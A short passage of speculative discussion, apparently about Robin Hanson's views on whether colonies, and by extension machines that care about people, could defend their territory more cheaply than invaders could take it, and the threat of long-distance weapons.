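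Machines would need less policing if each group could easily defend what it already had. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can protect itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If the same were true on Earth, machines that cared about people could keep their own territory safe however fast others grew elsewhere. But Hanson also thinks long-distance weapons might destroy a colony that would take too many resources to capture.
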